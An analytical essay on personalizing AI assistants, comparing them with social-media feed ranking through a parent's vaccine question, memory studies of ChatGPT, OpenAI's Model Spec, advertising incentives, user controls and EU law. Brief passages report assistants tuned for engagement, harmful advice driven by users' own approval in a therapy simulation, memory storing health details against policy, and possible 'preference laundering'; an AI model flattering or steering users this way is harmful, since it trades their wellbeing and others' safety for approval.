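| Which signals count as the user's values | An instruction Ben wrote, a remark from last year, or his ratings of past answers | A related decision about which raters and ratings to use |
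| What the assistant may infer | Whether an interest in herbal tea implies distrust of doctors | Mostly avoidable |
| How much the child's interests count | Whether they can outweigh Ben's preferences | The same decision |
| What a user without a profile gets | The answer for a parent who has just signed up | This answer is the single standard |

#### Fact or value?

Anna and Ben probably disagree mostly about facts, since both want a healthy child. If Ben thinks the vaccine is more dangerous than measles, he is mistaken, and an assistant that adapts to the mistake works against his own goal. But a memory system could store the belief as "prefers to avoid vaccines", which makes it look like a matter of taste. A religious objection to the way a vaccine was made would be different, because no study could settle it.

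The developer of an assistant with one standard also has to draw this line, but tailoring makes mistakes harder to notice. If a shared assistant treats a false belief about vaccines as a matter of taste, everyone will get the same poor answer, and some doctor or journalist will soon come across it. A tailored assistant will give that answer mainly to people like Ben, who are the least likely to complain.

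Gârbacea divides what an assistant might personalize into three categories. Developers may freely personalize style, tone and format. Value-laden topics need safeguards, such as user control and openness about what the assistant is doing. Accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone. The reasoning is that style, tone and emphasis mainly affect the user, while false or dangerous content affects others. The vaccine question is hard to classify because it is both value-laden and safety-critical. Ben's second answer contains no false statements and differs from the first largely in emphasis, but that emphasis could lead him not to vaccinate.

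#### How much of the answer is personal?

Some researchers split the reward into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that depends on the user. A simple version for an answer $y$ and a user $u$ is

$$\text{score}(y,u) = (1-\alpha)\, s(y) + \alpha\, v_u(y)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the shared score, $v_u(y)$ is the estimate of how well the answer suits this user, and $\alpha$ sets how much the personal part counts. Say the answer that recommends the vaccine has a shared score of 0.9 and a personal score of 0.3 for Ben. The answer that calls it a personal decision has 0.4 and 0.7. The second answer wins when

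$$0.4(1-\alpha) + 0.7\alpha > 0.9(1-\alpha) + 0.3\alpha, \quad \text{or} \quad \alpha > \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

No amount of data about Ben can determine $\alpha$, just as none can determine the weight on replies in a feed. A developer could use a small $\alpha$ for medicine and a large one for film recommendations, but then someone has to decide which topics get which value. Letting users choose $\alpha$ is also a decision, because it allows Ben to give the shared score less weight on a question about his child's health.

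#### The child's interests

The child has no profile and rates no answers. The same is true of nearby infants who are too young for the vaccine and would be safer if older children had it. Their interests affect the answer only if someone includes them in the shared score or if the person rating the answer happens to care about them.

Gârbacea overlooks an advantage of pooled ratings here. An outside rater who compares two answers to Ben's question has no stake in Ben feeling vindicated, so the rater can judge the answers partly from the child's side. When an assistant learns from Ben's own ratings, Ben is judging advice about his own decision. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate advice higher when it takes their side. Outside raters usually don't have this bias, though they have others.

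Parents have wide authority over their children, and an assistant that lectured Ben could drive him to a worse source. How far the assistant should defer to him is a moral question. Tailoring alone settles it in Ben's favor, because the system measures only his preferences.

#### A parent without a profile

A third parent, who opened an account this morning, asks the same question. The assistant has no history to draw on, which is the "cold start" problem that recommender systems face with every new user. Kirk and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier research, grouping like-minded people and treating a newcomer like a similar existing user. This does little harm in a film app, but with a vaccine question it could mean that a new user gets a more skeptical answer because of where they live or how they write. Kirk and colleagues list this kind of profiling among the risks of personalization.

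The assistant could instead ask, which Gârbacea recommends whenever a system is unsure of a preference. Or it could give everyone without a profile the same default, in which case the developer again chooses a single standard for newcomers. That default probably matters beyond the first day, because people who never do the work of tailoring their assistant keep it. Kirk and colleagues worry that tailoring relies on users' unpaid effort, and that the work falls most heavily on minorities whom the default fits badly.

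With tailoring, a developer no longer has to decide for everyone how blunt an assistant should be, or how to balance tradition against novelty in planning a wedding. But the developer still has to make the hardest choices on the vaccine question. Tailoring also adds a largely new decision about what to infer from a person's life.

### What ChatGPT has recorded about people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* shows how one company has handled the question of inference. It draws on 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them. Their histories contained 2,050 memory entries. Of these, 84 (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a request.

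The researchers found requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they could have missed some phrased differently. A larger study suggests that this made little difference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined the histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and allowed for misspellings and requests in several languages. More than 95% of the entries were still automatic.

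Of the 2,050 entries, 52% contained psychological information. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention and 11% a belief. One, for example, noted that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. Any preference or goal counts as a desire, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that half of the entries were intimate. But an assistant would need to know someone's goals, intentions and beliefs to adapt to their values, and ChatGPT was collecting this information by default.

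A judge model rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased from what people had written, and another 14% as logical inferences. The rest had weak support or none, though some may have come from uploaded files that the judge didn't see. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fairly safe guess. But if Ben once asked about herbal cold remedies for his mother, the assistant might have made a similar guess and noted that he prefers herbal medicine. Months later, that note could shape what he reads about measles.

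Developers, rather than users, choose how much an assistant infers about a user's values, and these inferences can be bold. Kirk and colleagues describe a research system that builds numerical profiles of people's values from single remarks. Its developers took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence, and making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity. The developers of Sparrow, an early chatbot, instead gave it a rule against making assumptions about the user.

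Even an accurate record can give a misleading picture of someone. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting traits. A parent who was anxious about a vaccine for one week could be treated as an anxious parent in every later conversation.

OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the entries in the donated histories fell into the categories that European law protects most strictly, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory. Columbia Journalism Review contrasted the 96% figure with OpenAI's documentation on memory, which says "You're in control" five times. Users did have some control, since they could review and delete entries, but they hadn't initiated most of them.

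Both studies used data from before June 2026, when OpenAI introduced its current memory system, so their exact percentages are out of date. The new system depends even less on requests, and OpenAI says it should follow "implicit preferences," among other things. It also gives users a summary they can read and correct, where Ben could find and delete the note about herbal medicine. He would be less likely to question a true note, such as one about distrusting drug companies, and the summary wouldn't show him whether the assistant treats that distrust as a reason to explain more or to recommend less.

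### Who sets the bounds?

Kirk and colleagues proposed limits on personalization before assistants like ChatGPT offered much of it. Their taxonomy lists benefits and risks for individuals and for society, and the same feature often produces both. An assistant that knows its user is more useful, but also easier to become dependent on. One that seems more empathetic encourages people to form attachments and reveal secrets. Adapting to each user's outlook represents more of the world's values, but it can also reinforce people's biases and divide society into groups with little in common.

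The other risks to individuals are profiling, loss of privacy and the effort of giving feedback. For society, Kirk and colleagues add unequal access, malicious use, lost jobs and the environmental harm from training and running many versions of a model. They drew the list from earlier research on feeds, search engines and language models, so it covers what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Benefits and risks often share a cause, so a developer usually can't remove the risks and keep the benefits, and someone has to decide how much of both to accept.

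Their framework divides that decision among three tiers:

- Tier One contains fixed restrictions on material that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce them.
- Tier Two contains optional rules that the model's provider, or a company that builds an app on the model, sets according to its own values.
- Tier Three contains the user's preferences, which apply only within the limits of the other two.

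The rules can restrict what an assistant does or require it to do something. For example, a company could require its assistant to present several viewpoints whenever someone asks whether to legalize cannabis. A lower tier can never override a higher one.

In most countries it is legal to tell a parent that vaccination is a personal choice, or to dwell on rare side effects. Tier One therefore does little to protect Ben's child, and the question is left to Tier Two. Suppose a children's hospital and a seller of herbal supplements build apps on the same model. The hospital could require a clear recommendation that follows medical guidelines. The supplement seller could leave the question to the user's preferences, which favor its products. Both would comply with the framework unless the model's provider had set a stricter rule for everyone.

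Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They leave undecided what belongs in each tier beyond material that is already illegal, and they compare the problem to Britain's long argument over online content that is legal but harmful. They also assume that companies act in good faith or that regulators will make them. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model with no Tier Two. The framework does assign responsibility well, because it makes clear that when Ben's profile changes the answer about measles, a company has allowed it to.

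### The limits OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, works in a similar way but with more levels. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions from "root" rules, which nobody can override, through system, developer and user levels, down to guidelines. The two lowest levels matter most for personalization. Users have to override a user-level default explicitly, while context or their history can override a guideline without them saying anything.

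Suppose the Spec had a rule that medical answers should state the main risk first. Ben's history might be enough to override the rule if OpenAI had made it a guideline, but he would have to ask if it were a user-level default. Personalization isn't allowed to override anything above a guideline, so the strength of that limit depends on which principles OpenAI places above that level. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many principles as possible at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic.

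In the same list, OpenAI also promises that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information from its models, which bears directly on the vaccine question. This promise and the ban on overriding apply to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The company encourages outside developers to follow them but doesn't require it, so the supplement seller's app could legitimately give Ben less protection than ChatGPT would.

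OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

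The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He reports that OpenAI left unchanged a set of "red-line principles" that includes its commitments on personalization and safety information. Under the new guidance, models should use a person's history without overgeneralizing from it, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. They should also work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but Ben may not notice when a memory has shaped his answer.

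The new version also takes a position on what it means to serve someone's values. OpenAI wants its models to consider how users would respond to relevant information or a chance to think things over, as well as what they seem to want now. But a model shouldn't privately decide what a person "really" wants and act on that. For Ben, this would mean that the assistant tells him about the danger of measles even if he would rather not hear it, then leaves the decision to him. This is sensible, and arguably the best position available for an adult deciding about his own life, but OpenAI is still choosing for every user how to treat people who might regret a choice. The passage also concerns what the user would think on reflection, which isn't the same as what is good for the child.

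OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update with clearer rules for questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. If Ben asks how to protect his child from the autism that the vaccine causes, an assistant that adapts to him still shouldn't accept the false claim that the vaccine causes autism.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution for its model Claude, emphasizes character and virtue. This affects how people can dispute a tailored answer, because it is easier to show that an assistant broke a rule than that it showed poor character. But rules cover mainly the cases their authors thought of, and Mowshowitz's main complaint about the Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

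### Advertising and time on site

Facebook had a published purpose too, and it still hesitated to give up engagement. OpenAI now has some of the same incentives, because it has shown ads in ChatGPT since February 2026. It says the ads don't affect the assistant's answers.

If OpenAI keeps that promise, a drug company or supplement seller can't pay to change what Ben reads about measles. This matters a lot because readers can skip an ad but can't easily spot a sentence that someone paid for. Advertising could still influence an assistant in other ways, though. If ads appear at a steady rate, a version of ChatGPT that makes conversations 5% longer has room for about 5% more ads, even if no advertiser ever changes an answer. Chai Research made its chatbots' conversations much longer just by choosing among their draft replies.

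The Model Spec addresses this risk in a separate commitment, "No other objectives", where OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Feed companies rarely make such a direct commitment in writing. But OpenAI has to decide what counts as "non-beneficial". An hour with a patient tutor benefits the user, an hour of reassurance at 3 a.m. might or might not, and OpenAI earns money from both if the user sees ads. The commitment also concerns only how OpenAI optimizes responses, which leaves open how it chooses features and notifications or decides how much memory records.

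Memory could make the incentive stronger than it was for feeds. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* points out that ad-funded platforms mainly need broad categories of interest, such as "new parents". ChatGPT's memory holds people's goals, intentions and beliefs, because it needs them to keep a long-running conversation coherent. A company that has such a record and also sells advertising will feel some pressure to use the record for ads. Gârbacea warns of a slower danger called "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people toward commercially valuable wants and then serves those wants as if they had been the users' own. There is no evidence that ChatGPT does this. But fitting an assistant to each user's current preferences would offer no protection against it, because the assistant would still be satisfying those preferences after the system had changed them.

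### Are published limits better than hidden weights?

A defender of tailored assistants could accept all of this and reply that somebody always has to choose, so the choices should be judged by whether they are public and open to challenge. Facebook's staff privately decided how much an angry reaction counted in ranking posts, and outsiders learned of it from leaked documents. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes its principles, the order in which they apply and the changes it makes to them.

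The reply is strong, and recent events support it. Because both versions of the Model Spec are public, Mowshowitz could object that OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override, and that it had treated passages on curiosity and love of humanity as mere style. Nobody could have argued with Facebook in this way in 2018. OpenAI has also released tests that measure how well its models follow the Spec, which help outsiders study and criticize the models' behavior.

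However, a published principle is less exact than a published weight like those in X's code. No line in the Model Spec shows how much weight Ben's distrust of drug companies gets relative to his child's safety, because a trained model settles that case by case. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target its models don't yet fully meet. A tailored assistant is also harder to check than a shared one. A tester who asks about measles from a new account will see the answer for people without a profile, which could be excellent while Ben's is poor. Useful tests would have to repeat the same question with many profiles and compare the answers.

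Users who can object to limits on personalization may still have no say in setting them. Gârbacea suggests that these limits could gain legitimacy the way laws do, through open deliberation and procedures for challenging them, even among people who disagree about values. So far, OpenAI invites feedback but makes the decisions itself. Kirk and colleagues would have governments set the outermost limits, but companies would still decide how to handle questions like Ben's, where the harmful answer is usually legal.

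The memory study shows that an effective challenge requires a published standard and records to compare with it. OpenAI had published a rule against saving sensitive details without a request, which gave grounds to object to the health notes instead of treating them as just another feature. European law gave 80 people the right to obtain their own records, without which the only available description of the memory system would have been OpenAI's own.

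## Which remedies worked for feeds, and would they work for assistants?

Publishing an assistant's rules lets outsiders criticize them, but it doesn't give a user like Ben a way to change the answers he gets. People have tried four kinds of remedy for feeds: giving users controls, asking them what they value, changing what the ranking rewards, and passing laws. The best evidence is for changing what the ranking rewards, although the effects are small.

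### Buttons, settings and defaults

TikTok is a hard test for user controls because its feed depends heavily on how long people watch each video and less on whom they follow. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on simulated phones to test whether a user can get rid of a topic. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed and watched only those on its topic. The topic made up 38 to 44.5% of the 200 videos, compared with 1.5 to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

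The researchers then copied an account's viewing history to new accounts to test different reactions from the same starting point. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of a new account's feed when it kept watching them, 16% when it skipped them, and 4.75% when it marked them "Not interested". The last figure was about the same as for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking.

So the button works, at least for a bot that presses it every time. In ten of 15 longer runs across the three topics, it reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. But TikTok hides the button in the share menu or behind a long press. Its effect also didn't always last. When accounts that had used the button started watching the topic again, the topic returned to the feed in five of the 15 runs, compared with 11 for accounts that had only skipped videos.

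Whether that is a fault depends on the person. Someone who got bored with cooking and later took it up again would want the recipes back. Someone who slips while trying to quit gambling wouldn't want more betting videos, but the feed gets the same signal from both.

Much less is known about how many people use these controls. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), an audit of similar buttons on YouTube, notes that nobody knew how many users were aware of each button. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few people use such features, partly because they are hard to use or don't seem to work. People may stick with default settings for the same reasons. When the experiment on X's algorithm began, about three quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed, though some of them surely preferred it.

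More people might use better controls. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe many existing settings as blunt on/off switches. They built a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for five kinds of data, including searches, declared interests and friends' activity. Users could also choose whether recent or long-term behavior should matter more, and a mark on each video showed which data had most influenced its recommendation. The 19 people who tried it said the features helped them understand and influence recommendations, but a mock-up can't show whether people would use the sliders every day.

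Editing an assistant's memory or instructions looks like a much better control than pressing "Not interested", which rejects one video without giving a reason. A user can tell an assistant to suggest vegetarian recipes except when their brother is visiting, and the assistant can follow that immediately, without retraining.

But people may not use this control much either. Few of the memory entries in the donated ChatGPT histories followed a request from the user. A deleted note could also return if the system writes notes from past chats. If Ben deletes the note about herbal medicine but keeps the old conversation about cold remedies, the system could draw the same conclusion again. Researchers could test for this as Kaplan and colleagues did, by copying an account, deleting a note from one copy and asking both copies the same questions for several weeks. Showing which note shaped an answer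 would also help Ben know which one to delete.

### Letting users weight their values

A "Not interested" button only lets people reject what a feed has already shown them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that asks people what they want a feed to express. It uses the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' study of X. GPT-4o scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The post's total is

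$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_{u,k}\, v_{i,k}$$

where $v_{i,k}$ is post $i$'s score on value $k$ and $w_{u,k}$ is user $u$'s weight on that value. This resembles the engagement formula, except that the user sets the weights. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets a total of 3, while one that scores 0 and 6 gets −3.

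In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The system then ranked posts from each user's feed by one of that user's most important values and showed this ranking beside X's own, with neither labeled. Users identified the value-based feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who adjusted one value recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, but those who adjusted several recognized it only 61.5% of the time. This is a weakness in a control panel, because people who can hardly tell whether a setting worked will struggle to correct it.

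The researchers also used Kendall's tau to compare the two rankings for the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values. Tau is the share of pairs of posts that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance.

The researchers conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation supports this but probably exaggerates the mismatch. X's algorithm had already chosen all of these posts for the user, and the comparison leaves out how well that choice matched the user's values. Random errors in GPT-4o's labels would also push the correlation toward zero. Because people used the system for only one session, the study can't show whether they would have kept the new feed or been better off with it.

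#### Would people build their own echo chambers?

People who choose their own values may end up seeing only posts that reinforce them. The researchers suggest limiting how far one user can raise or lower a value compared with the rest of the population, so that nobody can completely mute opposing values. A feed could also include posts that express opposing values but that many people appreciate.

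Evidence conflicts on how serious this risk is. In Milli and colleagues' experiment, feeds built from stated preferences contained fewer tweets from the other political side. But in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 arranged feeds from 15 real Facebook posts. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as one ranked by engagement and put more trustworthy sources at the top.

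The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Milli and colleagues' participants rated tweets for themselves. The young adults designed a feed for an invented person, such as a liberal activist, which encourages people to think about what would be good for someone instead of what they would enjoy. The researchers had also chosen the 15 posts to be politically varied, so making a one-sided feed took some effort.

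The same study shows how hard it is to measure the gap between what people say and what they do. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't react to them any more often.

The researchers counted a person as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality kind of post after giving that kind one coin or less. Of the 38 people they could assess, 34 met this test, and the researchers invited only those 34 to interviews. But splitting ten coins evenly over eight posts leaves most posts with one coin, so almost anyone who reacted to a low-quality post would meet the test. The participants' explanations of the gap are more useful. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and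 then getting many similar posts they didn't want.

### Preferences about preferences

Designers can have an accurate list of someone's values and still not know which changes in themselves that person would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that designers need to know this before they can prevent manipulation. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a person can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them.

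Suppose an app's recommendations have turned two viewers with identical viewing histories from cooking videos to poker. One is glad to have found a hobby, while the other wishes they had never seen a poker video. A causal analysis can show that the app changed both of them, but not which change was welcome. A method that penalizes departures from "safe" shifts would treat the two viewers alike. Ashton and Franklin conclude that only the viewers' meta-preferences, their preferences about what they prefer, can separate the cases. They add that people also care how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to learn to love opera from a friend but object if an app instilled the same love by wearing them down.

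This is a strong argument against relying on causal tests alone, but meta-preferences aren't enough either. A person may welcome a change that harms others, such as growing contempt for their neighbors' religion. A system that respects meta-preferences could also try to change them first, then alter the person's tastes with their approval. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this possibility and leave open how easy it would be, though they think meta-preferences are fairly stable. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

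It's hard to learn which of their own preferences people endorse. Clicks don't help, because a guilty pleasure and an ordinary one can produce the same clicks. Ashton and Franklin suggest warning people how a recommendation might change them, much as film ratings warn about content. They also suggest showing people what the system has inferred, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals can say they aren't a fan. The warnings would require accurately predicting how people will change, which is hard even for simulated users. And a single video usually has too small an effect to justify a warning, even if hundreds together change someone's tastes.

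An assistant has an advantage here because it can ask users what they want. A user could write in their instructions, "I'm trying to drink less, so don't help me talk myself into it." In the therapy simulation, an instruction like this could have counted against a user's approval of harmful advice. But someone would still have to decide whether last month's instruction outweighs what the user says tonight. The old instruction needs enough weight to be useful, but not so much that it binds people who have really changed their minds.

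### How well do assistants infer what people want?

Assistants usually don't ask, so they have to infer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested how well models do this, using real conversations instead of the invented users in most studies. They divided the task into three steps: extracting lasting facts about a user from past chats, deciding which facts matter for a new request, and using those facts in the answer. Paid annotators judged the results.

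Models made mistakes at every step. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the extracted facts when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. In another 16%, the model attributed details of the task to the user. For example, it listed five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter as the experience of the person who had asked for the letter.

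The models also marked too much of this information as relevant. Annotators judged that about 20% of the facts should affect the answer to a given request, while the models selected 40 to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score of the five main models. Given a profile of 100 facts, 20 of them relevant, its measured error rates imply that it would select about 17 of the relevant facts and about 28 irrelevant ones.

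For the last step, the researchers gave the models only facts that annotators had judged relevant. Even so, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral on average, while personalization made the answers of some open models worse. Language models used as judges gave higher ratings than people did. Several rated answers higher for phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which made almost no difference to the human annotators' ratings.

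This seems to conflict with the small test of few-shot preference optimization, in which people judged answers written for them and usually preferred the personalized ones. Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged what would suit a stranger, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The actual user might have liked some of the answers they found no better. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that models draw bad inferences than that users dislike the results.

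Some of the errors look fixable. In a trial with 250 facts, a small model trained on the annotators' judgments flagged doubtful facts for revision, which raised the share of facts people accepted from 58% to over 90%. Predicting how people will rate the final personalized answer is harder, and reward models trained to do it reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual ratings. Until these models improve, an assistant that asks about important preferences will probably serve people better than one that guesses.

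### Changing what the feed rewards

A platform can change everyone's feed by changing the ranking objective, without the effort that controls and questionnaires require from users. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago could run an experiment without its cooperation. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, a "diversified extremity" feed, ranked constructive posts higher and ranked toxic posts and people who post constantly lower.

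The engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed consistently showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. It also gave them a more accurate idea of how inappropriate others found toxic posts. After the election, people using it enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed did.

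The enjoyment result matters most, because a feed designed to demote toxic posts would be expected to contain fewer of them. It is evidence against the assumption that people who click on outrage must enjoy it. But the feed changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from limiting the influence of extreme users. Bluesky's users also lean left. The engagement feed had no significant effect on what people posted, liked or shared.

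A larger experiment had less encouraging results for users' experience. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. The others added credible news, replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, or recommended posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

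On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of the gap's long-run growth in the United States. But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The polarization result passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it was one of ten main outcomes, so chance is a more serious possibility than that threshold suggests. The estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, which makes the result more credible.

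The two experiments conflict less than their averages suggest. The rankings that added news or contradicted stereotypes caused most of the decline in user experience. The ranking that demoted insults and outrage was the most similar to the Bluesky feed, and it reduced polarization without significantly worsening user experience.

These remedies also seem to have little effect on how much people use the platforms. Stray and colleagues' alternatives reduced use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and Reddit by 12, but increased use of X by 19. In another experiment on X, described in The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. A company that wants to maximize time spent might still refuse to make such changes, but these results give it little reason to fear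 that users will leave.

#### A new objective for an assistant

Changing an assistant's training reward is equivalent to changing a feed's ranking objective. Meta's chatbot changed noticeably when its developers put more weight on hearts. Rewarding something else should therefore also change an assistant's behavior, but deciding what to reward is harder.

Limiting the influence of extreme users would help only in part. A company could cap how much any one person's ratings count in a shared reward model, so that a few heavy raters couldn't shape the assistant's behavior for everyone. But extreme users of a feed mainly affect what other people see, while an extreme user with a fully personalized reward mainly affects their own assistant, and capping other people's ratings wouldn't change that. A cap also wouldn't protect the vulnerable users in the therapy simulation, because the harmful advice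 came from their own approval. To protect them, the reward would have to include something besides the user's immediate reaction, such as an outside reviewer's judgment or the user's opinion of the advice a month later.

Such a reward is also harder for outsiders to test. They can reorder a commercial feed with a browser extension, but they can't retrain ChatGPT or Gemini without help from OpenAI or Google.

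### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these remedies compulsory. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, most obviously a chronological feed. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's interests or behavior.

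The duty to explain is weaker than publishing a formula. A platform has to say which criteria matter most and why, but it doesn't have to reveal that a reply counts as much as ten likes. The right to a feed without profiling, like other controls, helps only people who know about it and use it, and it is unclear how many Europeans do. Those who switch to a chronological feed may see less outrage, as on Bluesky, but also more material from untrustworthy sources, as on Facebook.

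The Act now applies to ChatGPT, at least in part. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced its designation as a "very large online search engine". Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* dates the decision to August 31, 2026, and says the designation applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know what the duties will change.

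Much depends on what counts as search, because the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They expect many of the open questions to be settled only as the Commission supervises OpenAI. An option without profiling could mean that ChatGPT searches the web and chooses its sources without using memory. This would give users real protection, because in Hagar's experiment, memories about users changed which publishers the models cited.

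It might not help Ben, though. If he asks about measles and ChatGPT searches the web, he may have a right to results that don't depend on his profile. But if ChatGPT answers from its training and his stored notes, the duty may not apply, even though his profile could shape the advice just as much.
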